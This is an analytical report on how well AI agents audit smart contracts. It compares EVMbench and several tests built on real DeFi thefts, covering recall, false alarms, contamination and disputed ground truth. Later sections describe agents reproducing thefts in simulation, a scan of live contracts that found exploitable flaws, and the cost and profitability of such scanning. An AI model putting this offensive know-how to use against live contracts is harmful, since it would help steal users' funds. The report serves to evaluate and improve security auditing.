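
Some flaws were easy to find. All 26 configurations found the listed problem in a project called Canto, and they averaged 88% on each of two other projects. These flaws involved familiar patterns, such as a missing access check or simple reentrancy.

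The hard flaws mostly required an understanding of one project's own rules. Coinbase's Smart Wallet, for example, keeps a numbered list of its owners, and an instruction to remove an owner gives a position in that list. The same instruction could take effect on other blockchains, where the list might be in a different order, so it could remove the wrong owner. Only Opus 4.6 found this flaw. Only 4 of the 26 configurations found any of the four listed flaws in Abracadabra, a DeFi project, and all 26 missed an error in the direction a number was rounded.

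None of the 26 found either of the two flaws in a project called Sequence. Both were in the code that checks whether a signature is valid, and both depended on how several settings combine when one call takes place inside another. Peng and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, the best model in the test, looked at one of the faulty components and explicitly marked it as secure.

EVMbench gives an agent the same score, zero, for calling a flawed component secure as for not mentioning it. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the report. Suppose a human auditor has time to recheck five of a project's ten components and uses the agent's report to choose them. If the report doesn't mention the flawed component, the auditor has no particular reason to skip it, and it has roughly an even chance of being rechecked. If the report calls it secure, the auditor will probably give it the lowest priority,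 which makes the flaw harder to find than it would have been with no AI audit.

Running more agents would not have helped with Sequence. All 26 reports left out both flaws, and one called a faulty part safe.

If an agent's verdicts of "secure" were right 99 times in 100, auditors could use them to spend their time elsewhere. But Peng and colleagues describe only this one case and don't count how many such verdicts the agents gave or how many were right. A benchmark could measure this fairly easily by checking each component that an agent calls secure against the list of flaws.

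### Could the models have seen the answers?

OpenZeppelin, whose library of standard contract code is widely used, published a review of EVMbench two weeks after its release. The firm sells audits and was developing its own AI tools, so it had an interest in the matter. OpenZeppelin (2026) objects first to contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. Most of the 40 audits date from 2024 and 2025, and their reports are public. Opus 4.6's training data runs to May 2025 and GPT-5.2's to August 2025, so both models had probably seen many of the answers. Cutting off internet access during the test doesn't remove what a model has already memorised.

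The benchmark's developers added a distinctive string to some of their files, which lets AI companies recognise those files and exclude them from future training. OpenZeppelin points out that this does not keep the original audit reports, which were already public, out of training data.

Peng and colleagues make the same objection and estimate that about 36 of the 40 repositories date from before August 2025. They admit they have no direct evidence of memorisation.

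Their results give some indication of how much contamination matters. Three of the hardest projects, including Coinbase's wallet, had contests between March and August 2024, so the answers had been available for well over a year, but the average score on those three was only about 4%. Having an answer in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will produce it. Contamination could still have raised scores on other projects, where a model needed only a small hint. Nobody solved Sequence, one of the few newer projects, but a single project is too little evidence to settle the question.

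A proper test would compare old and new projects of similar difficulty. EVMbench has only about four new projects, and OpenZeppelin disputes flaws in three of them.

### Four flaws that may not be flaws

To avoid contamination, OpenZeppelin's researchers looked only at the audits from after August 2025. They concluded that four of the listed high-severity flaws can't be exploited as described. All four are in code for Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments.

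One of them concerns a payment channel. A customer locks up a deposit and signs a series of vouchers, each stating the total owed so far. The seller can collect part of the money before the channel closes. When it closes, the contract pays the seller the total on the last voucher minus what it has already paid, and refunds the customer the deposit minus the voucher's total.

Suppose the deposit is 100 coins, the contract has already paid the seller 60, and somebody closes the channel with an old voucher for 40. The contract then calculates 40 − 60. Its numbers can't be negative, so in an old version of Solidity the result would wrap round to 2²⁵⁶ − 20, a 78-digit number. According to the description of the listed flaw, an attacker could use this kind of error, called an underflow, to drain the deposit.

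But the contract uses Solidity 0.8.20, so the compiler's built-in check stops the transaction when the subtraction goes below zero. The network then undoes the whole transaction, and no money moves. The same happens if the voucher is for 130 coins and the contract tries to calculate the refund as 100 − 130. Developers can switch this check off for particular pieces of code, but OpenZeppelin says it does stop both subtractions here. The demonstration attack for the listed flaw works only under the old rules, which lacked this check.

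When the ground truth contains a mistake like the Tempo flaw, an agent that notices the compiler version and correctly reports no underflow loses a point, while an agent that ignores the version and reports one gains a point. The benchmark therefore can't properly distinguish a model that reasons well about safeguards from one that doesn't know they exist. Earlier tests on Solidity 0.8 found models making the opposite mistake of trusting the compiler to prevent errors it can't detect.

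The other three objections are similar. In one case, a reentrancy attack supposedly withdraws more than the attacker owns, but each repeated withdrawal reduces the attacker's balance, and the transaction fails once the balance runs out. In another, a voucher can supposedly be reused on a second network, but its signature is tied to the first. In the last, a customer can supposedly get two refunds by cancelling the same order twice, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without one.

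Four flaws out of 120 are worth 3.3 percentage points, so if the four are invalid, an agent that makes no mistakes can score at most 96.7%. Removing them would change Opus 4.6's result in the re-run from 47.5% to 49.1% if it had reported none of the four, or to 45.7% if it had reported all of them. It would stay first either way. In the middle of the ranking, where scores are close, four flaws are enough to drop an agent from joint 6th to joint 14th.

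OpenZeppelin also concludes more broadly that findings from public contests are too unreliable to use without expert review. The four examples don't support this very well. According to OpenAI, the Tempo material came from that blockchain's own security auditing and was included in addition to the contest material. OpenZeppelin didn't check the older audits, so its review gives no error rate for the contest flaws, which make up most of the benchmark.

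The benchmark's developers do not appear to have replied in public. The Decoder reported 120 flaws when EVMbench came out, but OpenAI's announcement now gives 117, with no reason for the change. The developers may have removed three of the four disputed flaws, or three others. Later tests by other groups have still used all 120.

### Recall since March

Scores have risen quickly. The table lists the highest ones from 2026, along with who measured them.

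| Date of test | System | Recall | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 45.6% | The benchmark's developers |
| February–March | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 47.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| By April | AuditAgent | 67% | Nethermind, its vendor |
| Not stated | Kai | 64.2% | Dria, its vendor |
| After late May | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 51.7% | Gao and colleagues |
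| After late May | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 65.0–65.8% | Gao and colleagues |

The figures for AuditAgent and Kai come from the companies that make them, and the benchmark's answers have been public since February, so a vendor can tune a product to the benchmark even without meaning to. Nethermind did run AuditAgent on all 40 repositories and left none out afterwards. AuditAgent originally found 74% of the flaws, but a filter meant to remove false alarms also discarded about eight real flaws, which lowered the figure to 67%.

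In April, AuditAgent's recall was 20 points higher than Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.5 came out the same month and nearly matched AuditAgent's recall in an ordinary coding harness, with no special preparation for auditing. When Gao and colleagues gave it access to published audit instructions, its recall rose to between 79.2% and 83.3% over three runs, the highest independent result so far. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the best recall now is probably higher.

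Part of the rise may come from newer models having trained on more of the audit reports, or on discussions of EVMbench itself, rather than from better auditing. Gao and colleagues concede that answers may have leaked, but argue that this matters less for their study, which mainly compares the same model with and without instructions. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what share of flaws GPT-5.5 would find in new code.

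Xue and colleagues' November study used 23 projects from 2026 contests and unpublished audits instead of EVMbench, which makes memorisation less likely. They also count medium-severity flaws and average the results by project, so their 70.3% isn't directly comparable with EVMbench scores.

When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times without the extra instructions, it found 79, 79 and 78 flaws, but not the same ones each time. The flaws from the first run accounted for 49.7% of the original prize money, and those from the second for 64.3%. The second run must therefore have found at least one valuable flaw that the first missed and, since both found 79, missed at least one that the first found.

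## False alarms: how many reported flaws are real

EVMbench gives an agent that finds 79 flaws the same score whether it files 100 reports or 1,000, even though someone has to read every report. Gao and colleagues counted the reports as well as the matches, so their September 2026 study is the best guide to how many false alarms come with the recent gains in recall.

The experiment tested seven combinations of model and harness on EVMbench's 40 repositories. Four used a strong model: GPT-5.5 in Codex, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Antigravity, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, in OpenCode. The other three ran the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Each combination audited every repository twice with the same task instructions, once without the 83 published skills and once with them installed. The agent initially saw only each skill's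 name and a short description, and chose whether to open the full text.

| Model and harness | Recall | Reports | Precision | Recall with skills | Reports with skills | Precision with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 65.8% | 274 | 28.8% | 80.8% | 293 | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 51.7% | 308 | 20.1% | 53.3% | 340 | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Antigravity | 39.2% | 170 | 27.6% | 41.7% | 189 | 26.5% |
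| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 30.0% | 298 | 12.1% | 34.2% | 316 | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 28.3% | 290 | 11.7% | 26.7% | 274 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode | 28.3% | 387 | 8.8% | 25.8% | 365 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 26.7% | 314 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 317 | 9.1% |

Without skills, Opus 4.8 produced 308 reports and matched 62 flaws. That leaves 246 unmatched reports over 40 audits, or about six per audit. GPT-5.5 left about five per audit, Gemini 3.5 Flash about three, and DeepSeek in OpenCode nearly nine. Some of these may be duplicates, because the calculation counts each flaw once even if several reports describe it.

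Gao and colleagues ran this comparison three times and found that the skills helped GPT-5.5 match more flaws but hardly changed its precision (31.8% without them and 32.4% with them). Over all three runs, it matched 236 flaws with 742 reports unaided, and 292 with 901 reports when it had the skills, so the 56 extra matches came with 103 extra unmatched reports. In the most favorable run, it matched 97 flaws instead of 79 and filed only 19 more reports. It is a little surprising that precision didn't improve more, since 46 of the 83 skills tell the agent to look for evidence or a feasible attack before it reports anything. However, GPT-5.5 opened only 27 of the skills, and Gao and colleagues don't say how many of those include such a check.

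### Unmatched reports that may be real

EVMbench lists only selected high-severity flaws, so the six unmatched reports per audit may include real flaws. Nethermind points out that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from such a list, and OpenAI concedes that it has no reliable way to judge what agents report beyond the listed flaws.

The number of real but unlisted flaws could be large. *On the Shoulders of Giants* collects the confirmed findings from 340 Code4rena projects, which include 1,048 high-severity and 2,443 medium-severity flaws, or about three high and seven medium per project. EVMbench's repositories also average three high-severity flaws, so if they are typical, each also contains about seven medium-severity flaws that count against any agent that reports them. All six of Opus 4.8's unmatched reports could, in principle, be real.

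Using a fuller list of known flaws and checking unmatched reports by hand does not eliminate false alarms. Hu and colleagues tested Heimdallr on 30 contests from another platform, Sherlock, and compared its reports with the complete contest results. They also checked the unmatched reports by hand and gave credit for any that were real. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, 47% of Heimdallr's reports were still false, even after its own filter had removed many others. That figure may not carry over to Opus 4.8.

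Some reports describe a real flaw but overstate its severity. *On the Shoulders of Giants* tested how well four older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rated the severity of contest findings. The models chose the right level only 36% to 38% of the time and often rated minor problems as medium or high. A client looking for threats to users' money would consider such a report a waste of time, even though the flaw exists.

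### Testing on clean code

Every repository in EVMbench contains serious flaws, so precision is higher there than it would be on well-checked code. Suppose only one project in ten has a serious flaw left, and Opus 4.8 would still find it half the time and file six other reports per project. Over ten projects, a reviewer would have to read about 60 reports for a 50% chance of learning about the one serious flaw.

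A test can measure false alarms directly if it includes code without flaws. Gulamov, in *CTFBench*, proposes scoring an auditor on two sets of small contracts. Each contract in one set has exactly one planted flaw, and the detection rate is the share of these flaws that the auditor reports. The contracts in the other set have no flaws, so every report about them is a false alarm. Gulamov divides the number of false alarms by the number of lines of code to get an "overreporting index". An index of 0.01 means one false alarm per 100 lines, or 50 in a project of 5,000 lines. A language model, DeepSeek R1, grades the reports and repeats the grading three times to reduce the effect of grading errors.

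CTFBench scores detection and false alarms separately. One auditor is clearly better than another only if it detects more flaws and raises fewer false alarms. Otherwise the choice depends on the user. An auditor that detects many flaws but raises many false alarms may be useful if somebody can check its reports. One that raises few false alarms but detects few flaws is dangerous to rely on, because its failure to report a flaw is weak evidence that the code is safe. A combined measure such as F1 can give these two auditors the same score.

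The method depends on the clean contracts having no flaws, which is much easier to establish for short examples than for real projects. Short examples also leave out some of the usual causes of false alarms, such as a safeguard in a distant part of the code. An agent's false-alarm rate per line on CTFBench may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on a large exchange.

Other tests with clean contracts have found models that flag almost everything as flawed. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Reasoning Approaches for Error Detection in Solidity Smart Contracts*, Sardenberg, Busson and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 contracts, half of them vulnerable, and asked whether each one was vulnerable. They report 99% recall and 54% precision for GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt. A program that always answered yes would get 100% recall and 50% precision. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the results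 for another model, o3-mini, imply more false alarms than there were clean contracts.

*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeated the early ChatGPT test by Chen and colleagues and again found high recall and low precision in GPT-4 and the far smaller Gemma 3, but not in every model. Two models with a different internal design, known as a mixture of experts, behaved differently from each other. A buyer therefore has to measure each model's false alarms separately.

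### Reacting to names

In *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) tested whether models rely on what the code does or on the names its author chose. They used 88 pairs of small, nearly identical contracts, with a flaw in only one contract of each pair. A reviewer who understands the code should report the flaw only in the contract that has it.

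In the original collection, the name of the file or function reveals which flaw the pair is about, even in the clean twin. Susan and colleagues ran 15 models on these contracts, plus compressed versions of three of them on a local computer. They then replaced the names with neutral ones and ran all 18 again. Average recall fell from 52% to 31%, so the names had accounted for much of the models' apparent skill. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of clean twins in which a model wrongly reported the flaw, fell from 29% to 23%.

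Susan and colleagues conclude that reliance on names leads to many false alarms, but with neutral names the models still raised four fifths as many, so names can't be the main cause. The study also counts a report as a false alarm only if it describes the particular flaw that the twin lacks. After the renaming, the total number of reports rose by a fifth, from about 9,100 to 10,900, while the number that identified the right flaw fell by two fifths. The models seem to have guessed more widely without the hints in the names.

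When the contracts used neutral names, the models could barely tell the flawed ones from their clean twins. Grok 4.1 Fast in its reasoning mode, which tied for the best result, reported the flaw in 43% of the flawed contracts and 27% of the clean ones. The test did not include expensive models such as Claude Opus 4.5, and each model answered a single prompt instead of working as an agent. Stronger agents may well depend less on names.

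Language models probably still depend on names to some extent when they read code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed parts of ordinary programs without changing what the programs do. Performance generally fell across the models they tested, and misleading names often shifted the answers towards the meaning they suggested. The effect persisted under different prompts and after further training. Names in honestly written code are useful evidence, and human reviewers use them too, but whoever writes a contract can choose wording that sways a model reviewer.

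### Missing the safeguard

In larger projects, the safeguard may be in a different function from the apparent flaw. Hu and colleagues give the example of a function that looks open to reentrancy but is safe because the function that calls it has a lock against repeated entry. A model that reads only the inner function will report a flaw. *SmartPoC* (2025) describes the same mistake with access control. Two model-based tools reported missing permission checks although the calling function had already made them. Many of the tools' other false alarms gave general security advice with no route to an attack, or described code that wasn't in the contract.

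Heimdallr tells its model to assume that an attacker has almost unlimited money and that other contracts return false answers. These assumptions help the model find subtle attacks, but they probably also lead it to report flaws that depend on a dishonest developer or a broken price feed.

The compiler can also supply a safeguard that a reviewer overlooks. Xiao and colleagues compared Solidity versions and found that models tended to report an overflow in old code unless the contract used a protective arithmetic library. The same report is usually a false alarm in code for version 0.8, which has built-in checks. Some other kinds of flaw no longer occur in version 0.8, and *SmartPoC* had to drop them when it converted a set of old test contracts to that version.

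A model can also repeat another tool's false alarms. When Susan and colleagues added Slither's warnings to the prompt, one version of Qwen3 gave answers that matched Slither's about four and a half times as often as before. Telling the models to try to disprove the warnings didn't stop this, and some produced plausible arguments for them instead. On these contracts, the warnings still helped more than they hurt, raising average recall from 31% to 38% and the false-alarm rate by less than a percentage point.

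Gao and colleagues don't sort the unmatched reports by cause, so it is unclear which of these errors is most common in current agents.

### What a filter throws away

The simplest remedy is a stricter prompt. Susan and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the models to work out the contract's essential rules, look for ways to break them, and report only realistic threats. The average false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 16%, but recall fell from 31% to 23%. The strict prompt removed about 28% of the false alarms and 26% of the correct reports, which is little better than deleting reports at random. The demand for realistic threats probably caused both drops. Sardenberg and colleagues asked only for more explicit reasoning, and they usually got higher recall and more false alarms.

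A second stage that reviews finished reports can do much better. Hu and colleagues tested Heimdallr with and without its critic, a model that rechecks each suspected flaw against the wider code. With Sonnet 4.5, the critic raised precision from 23% to 53% and lowered recall from 92% to 79%. If the code had 100 real flaws, a person would read about 400 reports and learn of 92 flaws without the critic. With it, they would read about 150 reports and learn of 79 flaws. The critic would discard about 250 reports, 13 or 14 of them correct.

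Hu and colleagues consider this acceptable because 92% of the real flaws the critic discarded were of medium or low severity and none was critical. The other 8% were of high severity. Nethermind's AuditAgent did worse in this respect. Its filter lowered recall on EVMbench by seven points, and every real flaw it discarded was of high severity, because EVMbench lists no others. EVMbench also cannot measure how many false alarms the filter removed.

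A critic can also dismiss a real flaw because it imagines a safeguard. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 on warnings about 1,411 real vulnerabilities in ordinary software. The agent wrongly dismissed 314 of them, or 22%, as false alarms. It dismissed fewer than 3% of the common injection flaws, in which a reader can follow an attacker's input through the code to the place where it does harm. It dismissed a much larger share of less obvious types, sometimes because it inferred a protection that didn't exist. Testing this filter only on injection flaws would therefore understate how many real vulnerabilities it discards.

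An auditor can require a working demonstration of a flaw instead of asking another model for its opinion. The *SmartPoC* tool has a model turn each report into a test that attempts the attack, then runs the test and compares values such as balances or ownership before and after. It confirmed 365 of 428 serious flaws from professional audits (85%), and about 99% of its confirmations were correct. Each check cost about three cents.

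The comparison of values is essential because a test can run without errors and still not show that the reported flaw is real. The researchers repaired 139 flawed contracts and had the tool recheck the original reports against them. In 64 cases the model still wrote an attack that ran to the end, but the comparison rejected 63 of these because no relevant value had changed.

This approach would lose about 15% of the real flaws in the professional audits. The true loss is slightly smaller, since at least nine of the 63 unconfirmed flaws were errors in the list. OpenZeppelin wants benchmarks to require a reproducible demonstration for every listed flaw, partly to catch such errors.

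However, the 99% applies to clear reports written by professionals. The researchers also ran the tool on the raw output of six automatic analysers, three of them based on language models, and had experts check samples of the results. Only 237 of 308 confirmed reports (77%) described real flaws, as did 14% of the rejected ones. Some of the analysers' warnings were so short that the model misunderstood them and demonstrated something else. How much a demonstration proves therefore depends on the test of success. The Anthropic fellowship project's rule that the attacker must end up with more money is harder to satisfy by accident.

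Some types of flaw can be checked more rigorously. *Validating Solidity Code Defects using Symbolic and Concrete Execution* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2025) combines Slither-based detectors and language models with a symbolic execution tool and ordinary tests. The paper demonstrates this approach on three types of flaw, including reentrancy and faulty access control, and lists the models' cost and inconsistency as limits.

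The remaining option is for people to read every report. If checking one takes half an hour (an invented figure), Opus 4.8's 308 reports would take 154 hours, which is about four hours per audit or two and a half hours for each listed flaw found. Hurried readers will also reject some correct reports, and none of these studies measured how many. For a contract that is about to hold $100 million, four hours of reading is still better than a filter like Heimdallr's, which discards about one in seven of the real flaws the model has found. Reading everything is harder to justify for a team that runs an agent after every code change, or for a contest organiser who receives reports from hundreds of strangers.

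## Contracts that were really robbed

An entry in an audit report can be wrong, as OpenZeppelin argued about four of EVMbench's listed flaws, but nobody can dispute that a flaw is real once a thief has taken money through it. Testing a model on thefts that happened after its release also helps with contamination, because its training data can't include them. However, tests on robbed contracts cover only flaws that some thief noticed and thought worth using, and like EVMbench they include no sound code on which to measure false alarms.

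### Twenty-two thefts in about three weeks

Peng and colleagues took their 22 thefts from two public archives, ClaraHacks and one run by the security firm BlockSec. Each theft had to involve money taken from a contract on a live blockchain after every tested model was released. It also had to result from a single serious logic flaw, in code that was public or recoverable from the bytecode, and the attack had to work again on an isolated machine. All the thefts date from after mid-February 2026, and the researchers finished testing on 8 March. Peng did the work as an intern at BlockSec, where Zhou also works. A security firm stands to gain from the paper's conclusion that agents can't replace human auditors.

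Each of eight agents read the code and wrote a report, and GPT-5 judged whether the report described the flaw behind the theft. Some agents have fewer than 22 scores because of time-outs and grading failures. The last column shows each agent's recall in the researchers' own run of EVMbench, using OpenAI's harness for GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Agent | Flaws found in robbed contracts | Share | EVMbench recall |
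|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 65.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 13 of 22 | 59.1% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 55.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 12 of 22 | 54.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, very high | 11 of 22 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 10 of 22 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5 | 9 of 21 | 42.9% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, custom tools | 6 of 20 | 30.0% | 37.5% |

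Opus 4.6's lead depends on the two unscored thefts. If both were counted as misses, its share would fall to 59%, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort.

Seven of the eight agents did better on the thefts than on EVMbench, even though they could have memorised the answers only for EVMbench. The thefts were probably easier because each contract had only one listed flaw, so an agent could stop searching after its first good find without lowering its score. The 65% is therefore poor evidence that an agent finds most of the flaws in a contract that has several.

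Six of the eight agents kept the same order relative to one another in EVMbench and the theft test, although Peng and colleagues stress how much the ranking changed. They note that GLM-5 rose from 25th to 7th, but EVMbench had 26 entrants and the theft test had eight, so it was second to last both times. GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort moved up, by a margin of one or two flaws. The only large change was Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall to last place. A buyer who relied on EVMbench scores would have chosen reasonably among most of these agents, but badly with Gemini.

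All or nearly all of the eight agents found the flaws behind six of the thefts. Each of these flaws was a clear error in a single function's arithmetic or the order of its steps. No agent found the flaw in four other cases, and only one agent found it in another five. The hard cases mostly involved several contracts working together, or a contract that relied on another service. Of the four flaws that no agent found, one concerned the initial setup of a replaceable contract and another concerned permission to spend a treasury's money.

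Together, the agents found 18 of the 22 flaws, five more than the best agent alone. Running several different agents would have helped here, unlike with the Sequence project in EVMbench, but someone would have had to read eight sets of false alarms.

Peng and colleagues describe one of the cases that only one agent solved. A contract had a function that only a particular exchange was supposed to call, but the function didn't check who was calling. Opus 4.6 reported the missing check. GLM-5 reported several unrelated problems but not this one. The paper lists missing checks of this kind among the flaws that agents catch reliably, but recognizing this one required knowledge of how the exchange communicates with other contracts.

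### One exact answer for each theft

A larger test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives lower figures. It uses 541 thefts from 2020 to 2026, taken from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of reproduced attacks. The agent receives a contract's address and looks up the code itself. For the roughly one-fifth of contracts with no published source, it has to work from decompiled bytecode. It must name one function and one of five types of flaw, and it scores only if both are right.

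GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 37.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 37.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 33.8%. Opus 4.6 scored 30.9%, less than half of its share in the 22-theft test. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. An agent in the smaller test could report any number of flaws and needed only one match, while CyberChainBench allows a single answer and gives no credit if it is only half right. GPT-5.5 named the right function in 51% of cases and the right type in 56%, and either would help a human auditor decide where to look. The agents' most common mistake was to call a contract's own accounting error a price manipulation, though Huang and colleagues admit that the line between the two is blurred.

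Scores also fell on newer thefts. For the 86 thefts from 2025 onwards, Opus 4.7's score dropped from 36.3% to 20.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 39.1% to 26.7%. Huang and colleagues state that these thefts came after the training data of every model they tested. That can't be true of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whose training data runs well into 2025. Still, fewer articles about the newer thefts would have existed when developers collected the data.

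The newer contracts may be harder, but another result suggests that the agents remembered some of the older thefts. When asked to carry out the thefts in simulation, Opus 4.7 scored only six points lower on the newer cases than on the older ones. An agent can name a flaw by remembering an article about it, but an attack requires working code. So the scores for older thefts probably overstate how well these agents would do on a contract that nobody has written about.

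### Thefts carried out in simulation

Researchers also measure whether an agent can take the money, using an isolated copy of the blockchain from just before the real theft. Their results differ sharply. Peng and colleagues gave five agents one attempt at each of the 22 thefts, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. A few months earlier, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had tested models on SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts robbed between 2020 and 2025. Of 34 thefts from after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19, or 56%. Opus 4.5 alone reproduced 13 of the 20 thefts from after 1 June 2025.

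| Condition | Peng and colleagues | SCONE-bench, 2025 | CyberChainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 22 | 34 recent ones | 200 |
| Attempts | One per agent | Eight per model | One session, with repeated checks |
| Time limit | 6 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Agent told where the flaw is | No | No | Yes |
| Result | 0 of 110 attempts | 19 of 34, three models combined | 43.7% of the thief's profit on average, best agent |

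The number of attempts can explain only part of the gap. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 10% of them will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 57% of the time. The same agent should have succeeded in about 11 of Peng's 110 attempts, but none succeeded. The time limit can't explain the gap, because the agents that failed had six times as long.

The money and information given to the agent probably matter more. Some thefts need a large sum for a moment, which the thief normally borrows. SCONE-bench gives the agent 1,000,000 units of the chain's own currency at the start, worth billions of dollars if the currency is Ethereum's. It also supplies the contract's source code, its balances, information about the exchanges involved and a tool that finds the best route for a trade. Peng's agents had to arrange the funds and look up the state of the blockchain themselves.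 They spent most of their time reading code and looking things up without settling on a plan, and many gave up after several failed transactions. According to the researchers, one of the most common causes of failure was not combining loans with the later steps of the theft.

Huang and colleagues' results support this explanation. Opus 4.6, which failed on all 22 thefts, recovered an average of 37.4% of the original profit in CyberChainBench, where the agent was told the flawed function and the type of flaw. It could also submit each attempt to a tool that returned the profit. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a test on past price manipulations. In these cases, an agent that knows the flaw is still far from knowing how to profit from it. According to Coinlive, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10% of 20 such cases unaided and on 70% with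 background knowledge drawn from real attacks. If that knowledge came partly from the same 20 cases, the 70% figure is too high.

Peng's result of zero is fair evidence of what a general coding agent could do with one attempt and no help. It is much less reassuring about real thieves, who can choose whichever setup works best, run an agent as many times as they can afford, and use what they know about earlier thefts.

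The result is also out of date. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports a new SCONE-bench run at Anthropic on 12 thefts that happened after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, reproduced all 12 within eight attempts each. It took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

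Cheng and colleagues calculate that the sum their best models can take has recently doubled every 0.7 months. This figure deserves little weight because the total depends mostly on how much money a few contracts happened to hold. In the 2025 run, two contracts accounted for 92% of it. The count of 12 out of 12 is more informative, though the sample is small. Because that score is perfect, this set of thefts can't show whether another model is stronger than Mythos Preview. Anthropic has released the harness and the data, but no SCONE-bench score for a later model appears to be public.

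Agents were worse at repairing contracts than at robbing them. Huang and colleagues gave them 94 replaceable contracts, each with its flawed function and a record of the attack. A repair had to stop the attack and still let past customers' transactions go through. They report that GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks but kept normal use working in only 1.1% of cases, mostly because its repairs also blocked legitimate callers. Repair scores with hints were far higher on EVMbench, but it used different contracts and checked repairs with tests written for the benchmark instead of a record of real use.

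### Two flaws in 2,849 live contracts

Every contract in these tests has a known flaw, but someone searching live contracts can't assume there is one to find. On 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, again in simulation, on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. These were the traded Binance Smart Chain tokens that had published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Each agent had one attempt per contract, and both found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

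One flaw was the unprotected fee collection that a thief used four days later. The other was in a function meant only to calculate a holder's rewards. Its developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only, so calling it changed the contract's records in the caller's favour. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers and got no reply. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with a volunteer security group, an anonymous outsider recovered the money and returned it to its owners.

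The GPT-5 scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw. Average revenue was $1,847 per flaw, so an attacker would have made $109 on each, or $218 in total. That profit is small, but Xiao and colleagues point out that most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, and that an attacker could skip many of those. They also found that newer Claude models needed fewer tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, to carry out the same theft.

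The costs favour a developer who wants to check a single contract. A scan costs about a dollar, and the agent must demonstrate a profit before a finding counts, so nobody has to read thousands of doubtful reports. But a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. In the benchmark, three models with eight attempts each failed on 15 of 34 contracts that thieves had robbed. Nobody knows how many of the other 2,847 live contracts also had flaws.

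### A vendor's 92%

The security company Cecuro reports the highest detection rate on robbed contracts. According to Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities*, the company tested agents on the contracts robbed in 90 thefts between October 2024 and early 2026. Its auditing agent found 92% of the flaws, and an ordinary coding agent on the same model, GPT-5.1, found 34%.

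Cecuro has published the list of thefts and the ordinary agent but kept its product private, so outsiders can check the agent's 34% but not the product's 92%. The company could also have learned from these thefts while building the product, even unintentionally, because the details were public. Security Boulevard gives no count of false alarms. A weak agent would make the product look better by comparison, and the 34% looks low beside the 45% to 65% that most general coding agents achieved in the 22-theft test, although the contracts and models were different.

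A large gain from a specialised harness is still plausible, since Xue and colleagues saw recall more than double on code they had not used for tuning. Cecuro reports that the ordinary agent tended to treat the review as complete after a handful of findings, even when it had not looked at large parts of the code. In some runs it used most of its budget on a side contract and never reached the flawed function. Reminders and to-do lists didn't fix these problems.

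### Has AI increased the thefts?

Many people in the industry believe that AI is behind the thefts of 2026. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, attributes billions of dollars in losses to attackers with AI coding agents. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and reasoning from press coverage, and the entry adds no evidence of its own. The OECD asks readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

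Blockchains record how much money left a contract and when, but not how the thief found the flaw, so loss totals can't establish that AI was involved. Some of the largest losses didn't even come from contract code. The exchange Drift lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026 after attackers took over its administrators' powers. *Drift Loses $285 Million in Durable Nonce Social Engineering Attack* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the company as ruling out a flaw in its contracts. KelpDAO, which had paid for audits, lost $292 million through a setting that let a single outside verifier approve messages from other blockchains. The security firm Runtime Verification notes that this setting was outside the code an auditor would read.

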